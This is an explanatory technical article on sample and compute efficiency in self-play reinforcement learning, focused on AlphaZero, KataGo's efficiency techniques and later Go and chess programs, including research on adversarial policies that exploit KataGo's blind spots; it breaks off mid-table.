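# Sample efficiency and compute efficiency in self-play and simulated-environment reinforcement learning

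## What a training sample is and what it costs when a computer makes it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. The program (the agent) sees the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a reward such as points in a game, and arrives in a new state. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to collect more reward in the long run. Most agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. In modern systems, neural networks represent both the policy and the value function.

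Each turn of this cycle produces a sample, which is a record of a state, the action taken and what followed. An image classifier learns from pictures that people gathered before training began, but a reinforcement learner generates its samples by acting. Collecting samples on a robot is slow and sometimes breaks the robot, so much of the research takes place in computer games and simulators, where samples are cheap. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) cites a system that processed a billion frames of DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional simulator, for 25 dollars.

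Sample efficiency measures how few samples an agent needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and compute efficiency measures how little total computation it needs to get there. For a robot these are clearly different quantities, because collecting samples takes motor time and learning from them takes processor time. In a simulator, a computer both makes the samples and learns from them, so both steps use computation. An agent that needs half the samples sometimes needs half the computation, but not always.

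In board games, an agent can train through self-play, in which one program makes the moves for both sides. It always faces an opponent of its own strength and needs no human game records. The simulator is only the rules of the game, which a computer can apply with almost no computation. Most of the computation goes into choosing moves.

### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, and most later self-play systems follow its design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its central component, a neural network that takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output **p** gives each possible move a probability. The value output v predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, as a number between −1 (a certain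 loss) and +1 (a certain win). Training starts from random weights, so at first neither output is useful.

Before each move AlphaZero improves on these guesses with a Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and spends most of its effort on lines that look promising. One descent through the tree is a playout (Silver and colleagues write "simulation"). At every position on the way down, the search moves to the child position c with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the scoring rule in its simplest form:

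score(c) = V(c) + k × P(c) × √(N_all) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value so far in the part of the tree below c. P(c) is the probability that the network's policy output gives to the move leading to c. N(c) is the number of playouts that have already gone through c, and N_all is the total for c and its siblings. The constant k sets the weight of the second term. Wu used 1.1 in KataGo, a Go program that overtook a strong predecessor with about a fiftieth of the computation.

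Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 100 playouts from it: 79 on move A, 20 on B and one on C. The moves' average values are 0.20, 0.10 and −0.10, and the network's probabilities for them are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With k = 1.1, the scores are about 0.28 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.45 for C, so the next playout goes to C, even though it has the worst average. If that playout also returns −0.10, C's score drops to about 0.27 and the search goes back to A. The search therefore retries neglected moves occasionally but runs few playouts on bad ones.

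When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the position, runs the network on it once, and includes the resulting value in each average V along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 playouts for every move in training. Before each search, it mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the root so that it also tried moves to which the network gave low probability. Dividing each root move's playout count by the total gives a probability distribution, **π**, which usually favours better moves than **p** does because it uses hundreds of evaluations of positions further ahead. AlphaZero then sampled its move from **π**.

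The program plays both sides in this way to the end of the game, when the rules supply the outcome z: −1, 0 or +1. Each position becomes a sample, stored with its search distribution **π** and the final result. A second process draws batches of stored positions and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value output towards the actual result, and the second pulls the policy output towards the distribution that the search found. The last term keeps the weights small, and the constant c sets its strength. The updated network goes straight back into self-play, where its better predictions improve the search, which in turn produces new targets for training the network.

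Each sample in this setting includes a search distribution specific to its position and a noisy game result shared by every position in that game. Ten thousand positions from a hundred games therefore provide less information for training the value output than ten thousand positions from a thousand games, so it matters whether a study counts positions or games.

AlphaZero used most of its computation to play games. In its Go run, it played 21 million games in 34 hours, and the network went through 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. Training therefore drew about 2.9 billion positions, or roughly 137 per game. If a game of Go runs to about 200 moves, the network trained on each position less than once on average. Generating each position took up to 800 runs of the network, while training on it once takes, by the usual rule of thumb, about as much computation as three runs. Silver and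 colleagues accordingly used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to play games and 64 to train the network. The two groups were different chip generations, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

A cleaner comparison comes from MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which learns its own model of how the game unfolds and searches inside that model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) used a single generation of chips throughout, with 1,000 playing and 16 training for each board game, and 32 playing and 8 training for each Atari video game. They attribute the smaller share of playing in Atari to a shorter search, of 50 playouts per move instead of 800, and to a smaller network for predicting the next state. If all the chips were equally busy, making the samples took 98 per cent of the computation in the board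 games and 80 per cent in Atari. Most of the computation spent making samples was search, and very little was the simulator itself.

### Replay buffers and old experience

A replay buffer stores recent experience for training. The training process draws samples from it at random, and new entries replace the oldest. MuZero kept the latest one million board games, while KataGo drew from a window that grew from 250,000 samples to about 22 million over the run. Neighbouring positions in a game closely resemble each other, and random draws make them less likely to be used together in training. A buffer also lets an agent use the same sample many times, which is the most direct way to reduce the number of samples it needs.

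Reused samples, unlike those in an ordinary dataset, come from a policy that is out of date by the time the network trains on them. Experience from an older or different policy is called off-policy data. In AlphaZero's case, the stored search distribution came from a weaker network, and the result z came from a game between weaker players. In games with rewards along the way, the problem affects the value target, which is the number that the value output should learn to predict. Agents commonly calculate this target by adding the rewards recorded over the next few steps to the network's current estimate for everything after them. The recorded rewards depend on the old policy's choices, and an agent that has since improved would have collected different ones.

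In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in one Atari game, Up'n Down, by comparing such targets with values estimated from the final agent. The average error was 0.657 for experience from early in training (20,000 steps) and 0.441 for experience from the end (100,000 steps), though it rose slightly before falling. One game is thin evidence for the size of the effect, but the direction is as expected. An agent with plentiful data can avoid the problem by training only on recent samples, while one with little data has to keep using old ones.

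Some algorithms avoid most of the difficulty by reusing data much less. PPO, a widely used on-policy method, collects a batch with its current policy, trains on it for a few passes and then discards it. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that readers can therefore learn little from the number of gradient updates alone, and recommends that researchers also report the number of environment steps and how often the agent reused old data.

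### Frames, steps and scores in Atari

Atari 2600 games are the usual test of sample efficiency, but their units often cause confusion. The console produces 60 frames per second, and agents normally repeat each action for four frames, a practice known as frame-skip. One agent step therefore covers four frames, and a common training budget of 200 million frames amounts to 50 million steps, or about 925 hours of play. A sample in Atari is one step, so a paper that counts frames will report a number four times as large for the same experience.

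The Atari 100k benchmark fixes the budget at 100,000 steps per game, which is 400,000 frames or a little under two hours of play. It goes back to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), whose agent, SimPLe, took 102,400 steps in each game. The benchmark has 26 games, and the agent learns each one separately. Kaiser and colleagues chose games in which either SimPLe or an established agent, Rainbow, did better than random play within the budget. The benchmark therefore leaves out games in which neither did, so a good average on it does not imply a good average across all Atari games.

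Raw scores in different games are not comparable, since a good result is 20 points in Pong and many thousands in Road Runner. Researchers therefore convert them into human-normalised scores:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 on this scale and the human reference player gets 1, or 100 per cent. In Pong, random play scored −20.7, the human scored 14.6, and Ye and colleagues' agent, EfficientZero, scored 20.1. EfficientZero's normalised score is therefore (20.1 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 40.8 / 35.3, or about 1.16. The comparison is fairer than it might look because the human players had about two hours to get used to each game.

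An average of 26 such scores can mislead. In Breakout the same agent scored 414.1, against 30.5 for the human and 1.7 for random play, which gives a normalised score of 14.3. That game alone adds 0.55 to the benchmark mean, which would be 1 for a player at exactly human level in every game. In Private Eye the agent's normalised score was 0.001. A single very high score affects the median less, but the median doesn't show whether the agent is slightly below human level in its worst games or has learned nothing in them. Papers usually report both, and anyone claiming "human-level" play should state which one the claim is based on.

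Atari 100k limits an agent to 100,000 steps but counts only steps in the real game. SimPLe learned a video model of each game and trained its policy inside that model for 15.2 million steps, about 150 for every real one, and none of these count toward the limit. Kaiser and colleagues list the computation and time this training takes among the method's limitations. At the price Dorner cites for DeepMind Lab, the 400,000 real frames would cost about one cent. DeepMind Lab is a different simulator, so the figure is only a rough indication, but samples in Atari 100k are clearly scarce only because the benchmark limits them. The limit stands in for the scarcity of experience in robotics and other settings where it is expensive to collect.

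### One equation for the bill

Dorner defines the sample efficiency of an algorithm as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score on a given task. Atari 100k instead fixes the number of samples and compares scores. Dorner prefers to fix the score because an agent that needs twice as many samples is clearly half as efficient, while twice the score need not mean twice the skill. Converting a benchmark result into a ratio of samples requires the training curves of both agents. Compute efficiency is defined the same way, but with S replaced by the total training computation, including the computation used to generate the data.

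For an agent that makes its own data, the total is

C = D × (g + σu)

D is the number of samples. The generation cost g is the computation needed to make one sample, which consists of running the simulator and choosing the action, including any search. The updates-to-data ratio σ is the number of gradient updates per sample collected, and u is the computation needed for one update, including any training targets the agent recomputes for it. Computation inside a learned model for training, such as SimPLe's 15.2 million steps, counts toward σu because it produces no new experience of the real game.

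An update normally uses a batch of samples, so σ = 1 with a batch of 256 means that the network trains on each sample 256 times on average. In Go, AlphaZero made one update for every 6,000 positions, again assuming games of 200 moves. Each batch held 4,096 positions, so the network trained on each position about 0.7 times on average.

Other researchers separate sample generation from learning in slightly different ways. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on robot control, divides running time into environment interaction and algorithm updates, but counts running the policy network as part of the updates. Under that convention, nearly all of AlphaZero's search would count as learning. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, the source of the symbols C, D and σ, count only gradient updates as computation and account for data separately, with a fixed weight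 per sample. That suits a robot, whose samples require resources other than computation, but self-play generates samples by computation, so C should include that work.

In a hypothetical example, an agent needs one million samples to reach some level of play. Each sample takes 100 units of computation to make, and the agent performs one update per sample, which takes another 10 units. The total is 1,000,000 × (100 + 10), or 110 million units. The table compares this agent with three others that are assumed to reach the same level.

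| Agent | D | g | σ | u | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 110 million |
| Half the samples, all else fixed | 500,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 55 million |
| Half the samples, 20 updates for each | 500,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 150 million |
| More samples, each from a shorter search | 1,500,000 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 75 million |

The second agent learns more from each sample without using more computation per sample, so both efficiencies double. The third is as sample-efficient as the second, but it trains on its data 20 times as intensively and uses more computation than the agent it was meant to improve on. The agent in the last row is less sample-efficient than the starting agent but uses about a third less computation, because each of its samples takes little computation to produce.

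The second and third agents fall on either side of 12 updates per sample, the point at which training on half the data takes exactly as much compute as training on the full amount. This break-even point depends heavily on g, the compute needed to generate a sample. If g were one unit, as it might be in a fast simulator with no search, the break-even point would be 2.1 updates. The more compute a sample takes to generate, the more extra learning an agent can do to avoid generating it without using more compute overall. When samples take almost no compute to generate, even a little extra learning outweighs the savings, so a gain in sample efficiency that comes from reuse will usually reduce compute efficiency.

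Extra updates also stop helping at some point, and Rybkin and colleagues note that raising σ carelessly can make an agent worse. *MATCHA* (2026), a study of several agents learning together with a world model, found that within a reasonable range, a higher σ improved sample efficiency but lengthened training. Performance per hour was about the same across settings and slightly better at the lower ones, apparently because they brought in fresher data for the same number of updates. The amount of computation per update also varies between methods. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two agents that each had ten million steps of experience. MR.Q, which does no planning, reached high scores well before Newt, which learns a world model and spends much of its time running it.

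Both comparisons use hours, which are related to computation but don't measure it directly. A thousand machines can play a thousand games at once, but each gradient update must follow the one before it. A method with a large D and a small σ may therefore finish sooner than its total computation suggests, if someone can pay for the machines. The equation ignores this parallelism. It also treats g and u as constants, although both change when a network grows during training, as KataGo's did.

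With those reservations, the equation can be used to check, case by case, whether sample efficiency and compute efficiency improve together. A method that lowers D saves computation in proportion if g and σu stay the same. It saves less, or nothing, if it needs longer searches or more updates to make up for the missing samples. Published results often give D and a score but not the changes in the other three terms.

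## KataGo: learning Go with a fiftieth of the computation

KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after training for 19 days on about 27 V100s, data-centre GPUs common at the time. This took about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF OpenGo had trained on 2,000 V100s for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years, so KataGo reached a slightly higher level with about a fiftieth of the GPU time. KataGo's author, David Wu, worked at the trading firm Jane Street and had far fewer resources than Facebook or DeepMind. Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

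Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at 41 TPU-years, or 5,000 chips running for three days. The 34-hour run that Silver and colleagues described in 2017 would come to about 19 TPU-years. Neither number converts neatly into V100 time, so the AlphaZero runs indicate only the general scale of such projects. The fifty-fold figure comes from the comparison with ELF.

### Measuring cost and strength

A GPU-year reflects engineering as well as algorithms, since poorly written software leaves chips idle. Wu therefore made a second estimate, which counts how often each program ran its network during self-play and weights each run by the size of the network. These networks consist of a stack of b similar blocks, each of which holds c numbers (channels) for every point on the board. Every layer combines all c channels into c new ones, so the work in a block grows with c², and the cost of one run is roughly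 proportional to

b × c²

The final KataGo network had 20 blocks and 256 channels, the same size as ELF's. By this formula, it takes about 24 times as much computation to run as KataGo's first network, which had 6 blocks and 96 channels. Wu counted KataGo's network runs directly but estimated ELF's from the average length of its games and its 1,600 playouts per move, then subtracted 20 per cent for positions whose evaluations the program had already stored. The ratio was again about 50.

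Wu calls this measure crude, and it leaves out the computation for training the network. That omission matters little here because, for most of the run, only one or two GPUs did the training, while 24 played games and two tested new networks.

Wu compared the programs' strength using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. He calculated the ratings from about 21,000 games among versions of KataGo, ELF and Leela Zero, a replication of AlphaZero that volunteers trained over several years. Each program used 1,600 playouts per move. The final KataGo network scored 76, and ELF scored about 0.

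Wu also ran three matches of 400 games against ELF on a single GPU. KataGo won 239 games when both programs had 1,600 playouts per move, 246 when both had nine seconds per move, and 254 when both had seven and a half seconds. These results imply leads of 69, 81 and 96 Elo points, each with a margin of error of about 36. KataGo was only slightly stronger in each match, so the two programs are close enough in strength to compare the computation used to train them.

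The comparison with Leela Zero gives a factor of about ten but is less certain. Some of Leela Zero's data had disappeared from the internet, so Wu had to fill gaps. Leela Zero looks more efficient than it was because it trained partly on games from ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the computation behind them, and because its final network had 40 blocks, which is an advantage in games with equal playouts. Bugs had the opposite effect, since they slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of its run.

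KataGo started with a smaller network and moved to larger ones during training. While one network played, KataGo trained the next larger one on the same games, then switched once the larger network's average loss had caught up. The table shows the stages, with cumulative totals.

| Blocks × channels | Day of last use | Games | Recorded positions | Elo (ELF ≈ 0) | Wu's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
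| 6 × 96 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | 23 million | −1276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | 55 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | 140 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 × 256 | 19 | 4.2 million | 241 million | +76 | superhuman |

More than half of the positions came from the three smaller networks. If the final network had generated all 241 million with the same number of playouts for each, self-play would have required about 1.7 times as much computation by the b × c² formula. The real saving is probably somewhat smaller, because a large network might have needed fewer positions to reach the same level. Either way, a small network can learn from nearly everything in a beginner's games, so there is no reason to use a large one to play them.

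### Getting more out of each game

Because all the positions in a game share one result, the value output would learn faster from many quick games, even if the play were a little worse. The policy output needs searches deep enough for their results to differ from the network's first guess, but with a fixed amount of computation, deeper searches mean fewer games.

Wu used playout cap randomization in KataGo. On a random quarter of turns, KataGo ran a full search of up to 600 playouts and recorded the position for training. On the other turns, it stopped at 100 playouts, turned off exploratory noise to play as well as it could, and did not record the position. The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts per turn. Since only one turn in four yields a training sample, each recorded position takes an average of 900 playouts.

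Suppose games last 200 turns and a million playouts are available. A program that runs 600 playouts on every turn records about 1,670 positions from eight games. With randomised caps, it records about 1,110 positions from 22 games, which is a third fewer policy targets but 2.7 times as many game results. After the first two days, Wu raised the caps to 1,000 and 200, for an average of 400 playouts per turn and 1,600 per recorded position.

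Wu tested randomised playout caps against fixed caps of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts, and the randomised version beat them all. The run with 600 playouts produced so little data that the network overfitted, meaning it memorised its training positions instead of learning general patterns. Wu doubled the replay window for that run but still suspected that overfitting had held it back early on.

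A second change concerns exploration. Wu found in informal tests that AlphaZero's noise at the root could fail to reveal a good move, because the move might look bad after its first playout and the search would then drop it. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of playouts to every root move c that has received at least one:

n_forced(c) = √(2 × P(c) × N_all)

The symbols have the same meanings as in the scoring rule, and P(c) includes the noise. A move with a probability of 1 per cent is guaranteed three or four playouts in a search of 600 and about 35 in a search of 60,000. Its guaranteed share falls from 0.6 per cent to 0.06 per cent, so a bad move takes up a smaller share of a longer search.

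Most of the moves that noise brings up are bad, and the playout counts also serve as the training target for the policy output. Without a correction, the network would learn to give bad moves more probability. KataGo therefore prunes the counts before it stores them, removing up to n_forced(c) playouts from every move except the one with the most playouts. Removing playouts raises a move's search score, because N(c) is in the denominator of the scoring rule, and the pruning stops before the score reaches that of the most-played move. A bad move has a low average value, so its score stays below this limit and it loses all its forced playouts. If the forced playouts have shown a move to be good, its score is already close to the limit and it keeps them. KataGo also drops any move that the pruning leaves with a single playout.

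In KataGo, the search can explore as widely as its designer likes without training the network to imitate that exploration. AlphaZero had to use one distribution both to explore and to train the network.

AlphaZero's network also had trouble combining information from across the board, because its convolutional layers calculate the values at each point from the neighbouring points, and information needs many layers to cross from one side to the other. In Go, distant parts of the board often affect each other. For example, the ko rule forbids a player to recapture a stone immediately if that would repeat the position, so the player makes a threat elsewhere first, and the value of a local fight can depend on the opposite corner. KataGo has global pooling layers in two or three of its blocks. They calculate the mean and the maximum of some channels over the entire board, and the network adds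 a combination of these numbers to its other channels at every point. A single layer can then spread information across the whole board, such as who is ahead, which affects how much risk a good player takes.

KataGo's network also makes several predictions that it never uses to choose a move. One is the opponent's reply on the next turn. This prediction has a weight of only 0.15 in the loss and adds almost no computation, since the search on a later turn produces the training target anyway.

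The predictions of ownership and score contribute more. A Go player wins by having the higher score, which depends on who controls each of the 361 points at the end of the game. AlphaZero's value output is trained only on who won. If a player loses because of a misjudged fight in one corner, that label doesn't show where the error was, and the network needs many games to learn it. KataGo also predicts the final owner of every point and the final score difference. When its prediction for the corner is wrong, the error is largest at those points, so training corrects the network's judgment of that corner more directly and takes fewer games.

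These labels require games played to the end. AlphaZero and ELF let a losing side resign. KataGo plays on, but once one side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns, it shortens the searches and records fewer of the positions.

Finally, KataGo's input includes some facts about Go that AlphaZero's network had to derive from the stones. The input marks groups with only a few liberties (adjacent empty points), stones that the opponent could capture in a ladder (a long forced chase) and areas that are safe whatever the opponent does. These facts contain no strategic advice. A short program can calculate them from the rules, but a network needs many examples to learn to do so.

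### What each technique contributed

Wu measured the contribution of each technique with ablation runs, which repeat the training with one component missing. Each run lasted about two days and used as much computation as 2.5 billion evaluations of the full-size network. He rated the resulting networks in about 147,000 further games, on a different Elo scale from the one above. The factor in the last column is how many times as much computation the reduced version needed to reach the same rating as the complete one.

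| Component removed | Elo after about two days | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Opponent's-reply target | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1168 | 1.55 |

Each technique saves less than half the computation, but together they reduce it by a factor of about 9.1. The first four do not depend on Go, although global pooling helps more in Go than it would in some other games, and they account for a factor of about 3.6. The other two, ownership targets and Go-specific inputs, account for about 2.6. The ownership targets could arguably count as general too. Their labels are specific to Go, but Wu suggests that whenever a result is made up of smaller events, predicting those events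 as well will probably help. Counting them as general raises the general techniques' factor to 5.9 and leaves 1.55 for the Go-specific inputs. Some of these ideas were later tested in a chess program trained on eight GPUs.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques work independently, which Wu's runs could not check. For example, randomised caps and ownership targets both help the network judge who is winning, so when one is removed, the other may partly compensate. The product of their two factors would then understate their combined contribution. Other techniques might work well only in combination, in which case the product would count the same gain twice.

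The 9.1-fold saving found in the ablations leaves a factor of 5.5 of the fiftyfold reduction unexplained. Wu thinks that 9.1 is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. Global pooling, forced playouts and the opponent's-reply target all had little effect early and more later. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation, but lacked the resources to rerun ELF or AlphaZero to check. The ablations also leave out at least two likely sources of savings. One is the growing network, estimated above to save up to a factor of 1.7. The other is avoiding very long searches. The longest fixed search that Wu tried was 600 playouts, whereas ELF used 1,600 on every move. If searches that long are wasteful, KataGo saved more by avoiding them than the ablation shows.

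How much of the fifty-fold figure counts as algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaZero simple and free of game-specific improvements to show that the bare method was enough. He is sure its researchers knew that many optimisations were possible. KataGo's gain therefore came partly from improvements that nobody had yet tried to make, and a second factor of 50 would be much harder to find.

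### Fewer games, and much cheaper ones

KataGo played 4.2 million games, a fifth of the 21 million in AlphaZero's 2017 run. The difference in experience is a little larger than that, because at least half of KataGo's games were on boards smaller than the standard 19 × 19. Still, the number of games fell far less than the computation. If ELF needed roughly as many games as AlphaZero, KataGo must have used about a tenth of ELF's computation per game to use a fiftieth as much overall.

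Shorter searches and smaller networks almost certainly explain most of the reduction in computation per game. ELF ran 1,600 playouts per turn, while KataGo ran 225 at first and 400 later, a four- to sevenfold difference. KataGo's smaller early networks account for up to another factor of 1.7. These numbers come from two different AlphaZero-style programs and can be combined only roughly.

At 200 moves per game, AlphaZero recorded about 4.2 billion positions, while KataGo recorded 241 million, or one seventeenth as many. But each position KataGo recorded took more playouts than AlphaZero's 800, because the full search and the three quick turns around it add up to 900 or 1,600. In the equation C = D × (g + σu), if a sample is a position, D fell by a factor of 17 and g stayed about the same, because KataGo's smaller networks offset the extra playouts. If a sample is a game, D fell by a factor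 of five and most of the improvement was in g.

KataGo also trained on 954 million sampled positions, using each recorded position about four times, compared with less than once for AlphaZero. The extra training added little computation, because an hour of training was no more demanding than an hour of self-play and training needed only one or two of the 28 GPUs. The ownership and score targets made the repetition more useful by giving the network more to learn from each position.

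Liu and Wang (2026), researchers at the Chinese company NetEase, went further and removed search from training entirely. Their program QZero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, uses a single network to predict how well each move will turn out and picks moves directly from those predictions. Each move takes only one run of the network, so generating a sample takes very little computation. The network then has to learn without the improved targets that a search provides, and most of the computation goes into training it. One GPU played the games and six trained the network, whereas AlphaZero used most of its computation to play games. After five months QZero reached a level that Liu and Wang compare to that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program.

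QZero trained on seven GPUs for five months, or about 2.9 GPU-years, which is twice KataGo's total, though on slower consumer cards. AlphaGo was also a weaker program than ELF. QZero is therefore evidence that self-play in Go can work without search in training, which many researchers had doubted. It is not evidence that leaving out search saves computation, because search makes each sample much more useful for training as well as adding to the computation it requires.

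### Training since 2019

The 19-day run was Wu's second serious attempt. The first, in February 2019, lasted seven days on up to 35 GPUs, and the 19-day run passed its final strength after three and a half days. A third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, overtook the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs. KataGo's training history estimates that the third run was 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as the second. If the earlier 50-fold comparison with ELF still applies, the third run was 75 to 100 times as efficient as ELF at reaching ELF's level.

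The third run continued for 157 training days. It ended with networks twice as deep as the second run's and about 1,000 Elo points stronger at 1,200 playouts per move. Over 200 of those points came in the last 12 days, when Wu repeatedly lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. A lower rate makes a network stronger in the short term but slows later learning. Wu had also lowered it at day 17.5 of the 19-day run. The timing of these cuts can change which of two programs looks more efficient, so a ratio such as 50 is only approximate.

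Volunteers have trained KataGo on their own computers since November 2020. By mid-November 2026, according to the project's website, 1,520 of them had contributed 106 million games and 5.4 billion recorded positions, about 25 times as many games as in the 19-day run. The project has also changed much of the program. In 2022 it replaced the search tree with a graph, in which different orders of the same moves lead to a single shared position, and in 2023 it introduced a network design that matched much deeper networks while running faster. In August 2026 it began to move self-play to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. In September it added that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance.

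It is hard to tell how much of this later progress is a gain in efficiency. The project's Elo graph compares networks at equal playouts, which favours large, slow ones, and its maintainers estimate that a doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 points. They also warn that ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. Training beyond ELF's level also used most of the computation that KataGo had saved in reaching it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo's strongest network had used over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days by late 2022. The 19-day run had used 513, and ELF about 27,000.

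### Weaknesses that Elo does not reveal

An Elo rating from games among similar programs measures how well a program plays against opponents that learned the game in the same way. These programs may share weaknesses that none of them exploits. If so, the comparison with ELF would show equal strength only against similar programs.

Wang and colleagues showed that such blind spots exist. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from games against that copy. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

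The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited a quirk of the computer rules, which leave stones on the board until they are captured. The adversary scattered a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too. Because those stones were still on the board, the territory did not count for KataGo, and the adversary won on points. Training the adversary took 20 GPU-days. A simple fix that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated the attack.

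Wang and colleagues then found a more serious weakness in the repaired version. Their new adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's network evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 playouts per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human, and 72 per cent against the ordinary version at ten million. Amateurs can easily beat the adversary because it plays poorly apart from this trick, and human experts have learned to beat KataGo by copying it.

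The second attack took a lot of computation to train. Wang and colleagues put its training at under 14 per cent of KataGo's 15,000 GPU-days, which is at most about 2,100 GPU-days, or four times the whole 19-day run. However, anyone who knows the trick can use it without any computation.

This weakness undermines the claim that KataGo is superhuman in every sense more than it undermines the efficiency comparison. ELF, Leela Zero and other leading programs also misplayed the same ring-shaped groups, and some of them lost to the adversary although it had never trained against them. KataGo's lower training computation therefore did not create the weakness, and the network that Wang and colleagues attacked had nearly 30 times the training of the one that overtook ELF. No efficiency ratio can be reported for play that holds up against any opponent, because none of these programs has achieved it.

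From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the fault by starting a small share of self-play games, 0.08 per cent at first and later a few tenths of a per cent, from hand-made positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One, which built a larger ring, beat the strongest network of May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 playouts per move. Another exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeated positions. This adversary beat a network from December 2023 in 91 per cent of games at 512 playouts per move, and its training took 6 per cent as much computation as its victim's.

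Tseng and colleagues tested two further defences. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary, trained with 26 per cent as much computation as KataGo, still won 42 per cent of games against it at 65,536 playouts. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, which limits how many rounds are practical.

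For the other defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, because the weakness might come from the way convolutions process the board locally. Their program took 563 GPU-days to train and reached about the level of top human players. A new adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games, again with a ring. So KataGo's recent switch to transformers is unlikely to remove the weakness by itself, although its new networks are far stronger than the one in this experiment.

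Because the type of network is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself gains little from building strange positions, and if both sides misjudge a ring in the same way, neither benefits from steering towards one. In the Go Magic interview, Wu similarly says that rings are rare in self-play and that the network applies to them a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups. He says hand-made examples have corrected the vast majority of KataGo's errors of this kind, but there are too many variations to cover them all. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, work on such blind spots continued through 2025.

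Self-play is efficient partly because it concentrates on positions that good players reach, but this also leaves gaps in what the network learns. Fixing those gaps requires data that self-play does not generate on its own, and Wu's 2019 compute figures do not include the computation for this.

KataGo's rating does reflect great strength against ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. He had a two-stone handicap, a head start of about 17 points. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and won by four and a half points, well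 under his head start.

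## Self-play after KataGo: a chess program trained on eight GPUs

KataGo achieved its fifty-fold saving in Go, and the same techniques might save less in another game. Braun tried many of them in chess, along with newer ideas, in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Braun's program started from random weights and trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight consumer GPUs (RTX 4070 SUPER). Renting the machine for the run cost $43.20.

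In that time it played 3.25 million games and recorded 209 million positions. Braun estimates that this took about 100 billion playouts, assuming 500 new ones for each recorded position. The table compares the run with AlphaZero's 2017 chess run.

| | AlphaZero, chess | Braun's program |
|---|---|---|
| Chips playing games | 5,000 TPUs | 8 GPUs, shared with training |
| Duration | 9 hours | 60 hours |
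| Games | 44 million | 3.25 million |
| Playouts per move | 800 | 300, rising to 600 |
| Positions drawn for training | 2.9 billion | 836.6 million |
| Network (blocks × channels) | 20 × 256 | 12 × 128, then 14 × 160 |

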